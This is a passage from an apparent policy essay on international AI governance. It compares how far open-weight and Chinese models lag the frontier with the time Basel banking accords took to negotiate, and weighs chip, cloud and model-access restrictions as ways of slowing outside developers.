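
### Fourteen years and three months

Open-weight models, whose weights can be downloaded, give a rough idea of how quickly outsiders catch up. For each one, Raschka looked for the first day a publicly available closed model had matched its score. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and an American closed model had reached its score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

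The gap in cybersecurity is wider. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* based its estimate on a comparison of GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, found a gap of four to seven months for slightly older models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. CAISI, the American testing center, called GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" at hacking than the strongest closed American models. These findings are compatible because models improve a great deal in six months.

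All these comparisons use models that outsiders can obtain. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the gap between what laboratories can do may be larger or smaller than these comparisons show.

The Basel Committee spent most of the fourteen years before the accord on other work, so comparing all fourteen with the gap in AI exaggerates the problem. The accord took 18 months after the United States and Britain published their proposal in January 1987, and the main text of Basel III took about 15 months from the G20's request. But even 15 months is five times the general three-month gap and more than twice the gap in cybersecurity, and banks then had years to comply.

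An AI agreement would therefore have to cover abilities that models do not yet have. If governments started negotiating only after a dangerous model appeared, outsiders would probably have a similar one before the talks ended.

### How long the leaders' restraint delays everyone else

Suppose the leading developers are about to release a model with a dangerous new ability, and a rule stops them. Outsiders are L months behind. If outsiders keep working at the same pace, they will have the ability in L months, with or without the rule.

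The rule then delays the first public release by up to L months but does not delay the outsiders' release. If the gap is three months, a ten-year rule would achieve no more than a three-month rule.

Those months could still be useful if the leaders gave banks and software companies early access, because these companies could find and repair weaknesses before outsiders released a similar model. Based on the cybersecurity figures, they would have six or seven months to do so. But a rule that also withheld the model from these companies would waste much of this advantage.

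The calculation changes if outsiders depend on the leaders for chips or for models to copy. Suppose that losing this help cuts their pace to a fraction r of what it was. They would then take L ÷ r months to reach the ability, so the rule would delay them by

(L ÷ r) − L

The table assumes that the rule stays in force until the outsiders succeed.

| Outsiders' pace after losing the leaders' help | Extra delay if they are 3 months behind | Extra delay if they are 6.5 months behind |
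|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | None | None |
| One half | 3 months | 6.5 months |
| One quarter | 9 months | 19.5 months |
| No progress | As long as the rule lasts | As long as the rule lasts |

If outsiders could only copy the leaders, a rule on the leaders would bind everybody. The true value of r is somewhere between these extremes and probably differs between chips and models.

### Chips and models as levers

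According to Parekh (2026), in *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, Chinese developers have relied on smuggled Nvidia chips, Nvidia chips rented in data centres outside China, and the outputs of American models, which they used to train their own. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, calls this dependence free-riding. The word here means copying or using American technology, not benefiting from American restraint.

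Access to models is the quickest lever because a pause on releases restricts access automatically. Nobody outside the laboratory can train on the outputs of an unreleased model, but outsiders could still learn from older models and published research.

Denying a laboratory new chips takes longer to have an effect, because it can keep using those it has. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that new AI computing capacity is doubling every nine months. If the world's total capacity grew at the same rate, the share held by a country that could get no more chips would halve in nine months. By then, developers who had been only three months behind the frontier might have caught up.

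Cloud companies can cut off access to rented chips faster, since they can close an account at once. ServerNews's *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), which relays a South China Morning Post report, says foreign cloud services will give China the equivalent of a million Nvidia H100 chips in 2026. The figure could reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

China would struggle to replace this capacity at home. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce roughly 1/25 as much total computing power as Nvidia. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, studied satellite images of one of China's largest AI data centres and estimate that it has about 7% of the computing power of the largest American one.

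However, a big advantage in computing has not produced a long lead. According to *America and China*, an essay by the technology analyst Dan Wang in Freedom Frequency, the United States has about seven times China's computing capacity but leads by only six to nine months. American chips and models may have helped Chinese laboratories stay that close. If so, the lead could grow once they lose access.

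The American government and AI companies moved to block all three kinds of help in November 2026. An illustration in Parekh's article shows the American lead growing from between three and six months to nine months. Under the formula above, this would mean Chinese developers had slowed to between one-third and two-thirds of their earlier pace, but it is too soon to measure whether they have.

Restrictions that slow outsiders do not necessarily persuade them to join. If the United States would deny China advanced chips even after China adopted a safety rule, the chip controls would give China no reason to adopt it. In banking, by contrast, a country could satisfy foreign regulators by meeting their standard. The controls also encourage China to build its own chip industry, although Somala and Bye think Huawei is unlikely to catch up with Nvidia by 2030.

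### Which lessons carry over

Three lessons from the banking evidence do not depend on anything peculiar to banking. Governments tend to defend their own companies when rules are negotiated, as they did for their largest banks in Basel and as France and Germany did for promising AI developers while the European Union was writing its AI Act. It is also dangerous to let companies measure their own risks, or to judge countries by their written rules without inspecting what companies do.

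The gradual spread of Basel standards is a much weaker precedent. It relied on foreign regulators and investors who could reward a country for adopting the rules, and a few holdouts did little damage. The Committee also had decades to correct its mistakes. An AI club would have less time, and a single country that stayed out could undo much of its work to prevent misuse.

The Basel Committee grew without weakening its rules, but it is less certain that an AI club could do the same. Many of the governments that joined the Committee in 2009 had little reason to protect large Western banks, whereas China would have its own leading developers to protect in an AI club. Britain's planned G20 agreement could provide evidence, because both China and the United States will take part. Leaked drafts and negotiating positions, like those researchers used to study Basel, would show which governments asked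 for weaker rules.

Scores for Chinese models over the next year could show whether the November restrictions work. Researchers should look at how fast those models improve as well as how far they trail American models, because the gap would also grow if American developers sped up.

Testing institutes could find out whether evaluations are reliable enough to support a binding rule. Several could test the same models without seeing one another's results, then check whether the models that did badly later caused more incidents. Regulators can make a similar check on capital ratios because many banks have failed. Serious AI incidents may be too rare for this check, and developers may not report them all.

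If the European Commission uses its new powers to order a leading developer to withdraw a model, the company could comply, challenge the order in court or leave the European market. The company's response would show whether the Commission has anything like a bank supervisor's power over companies based abroad.
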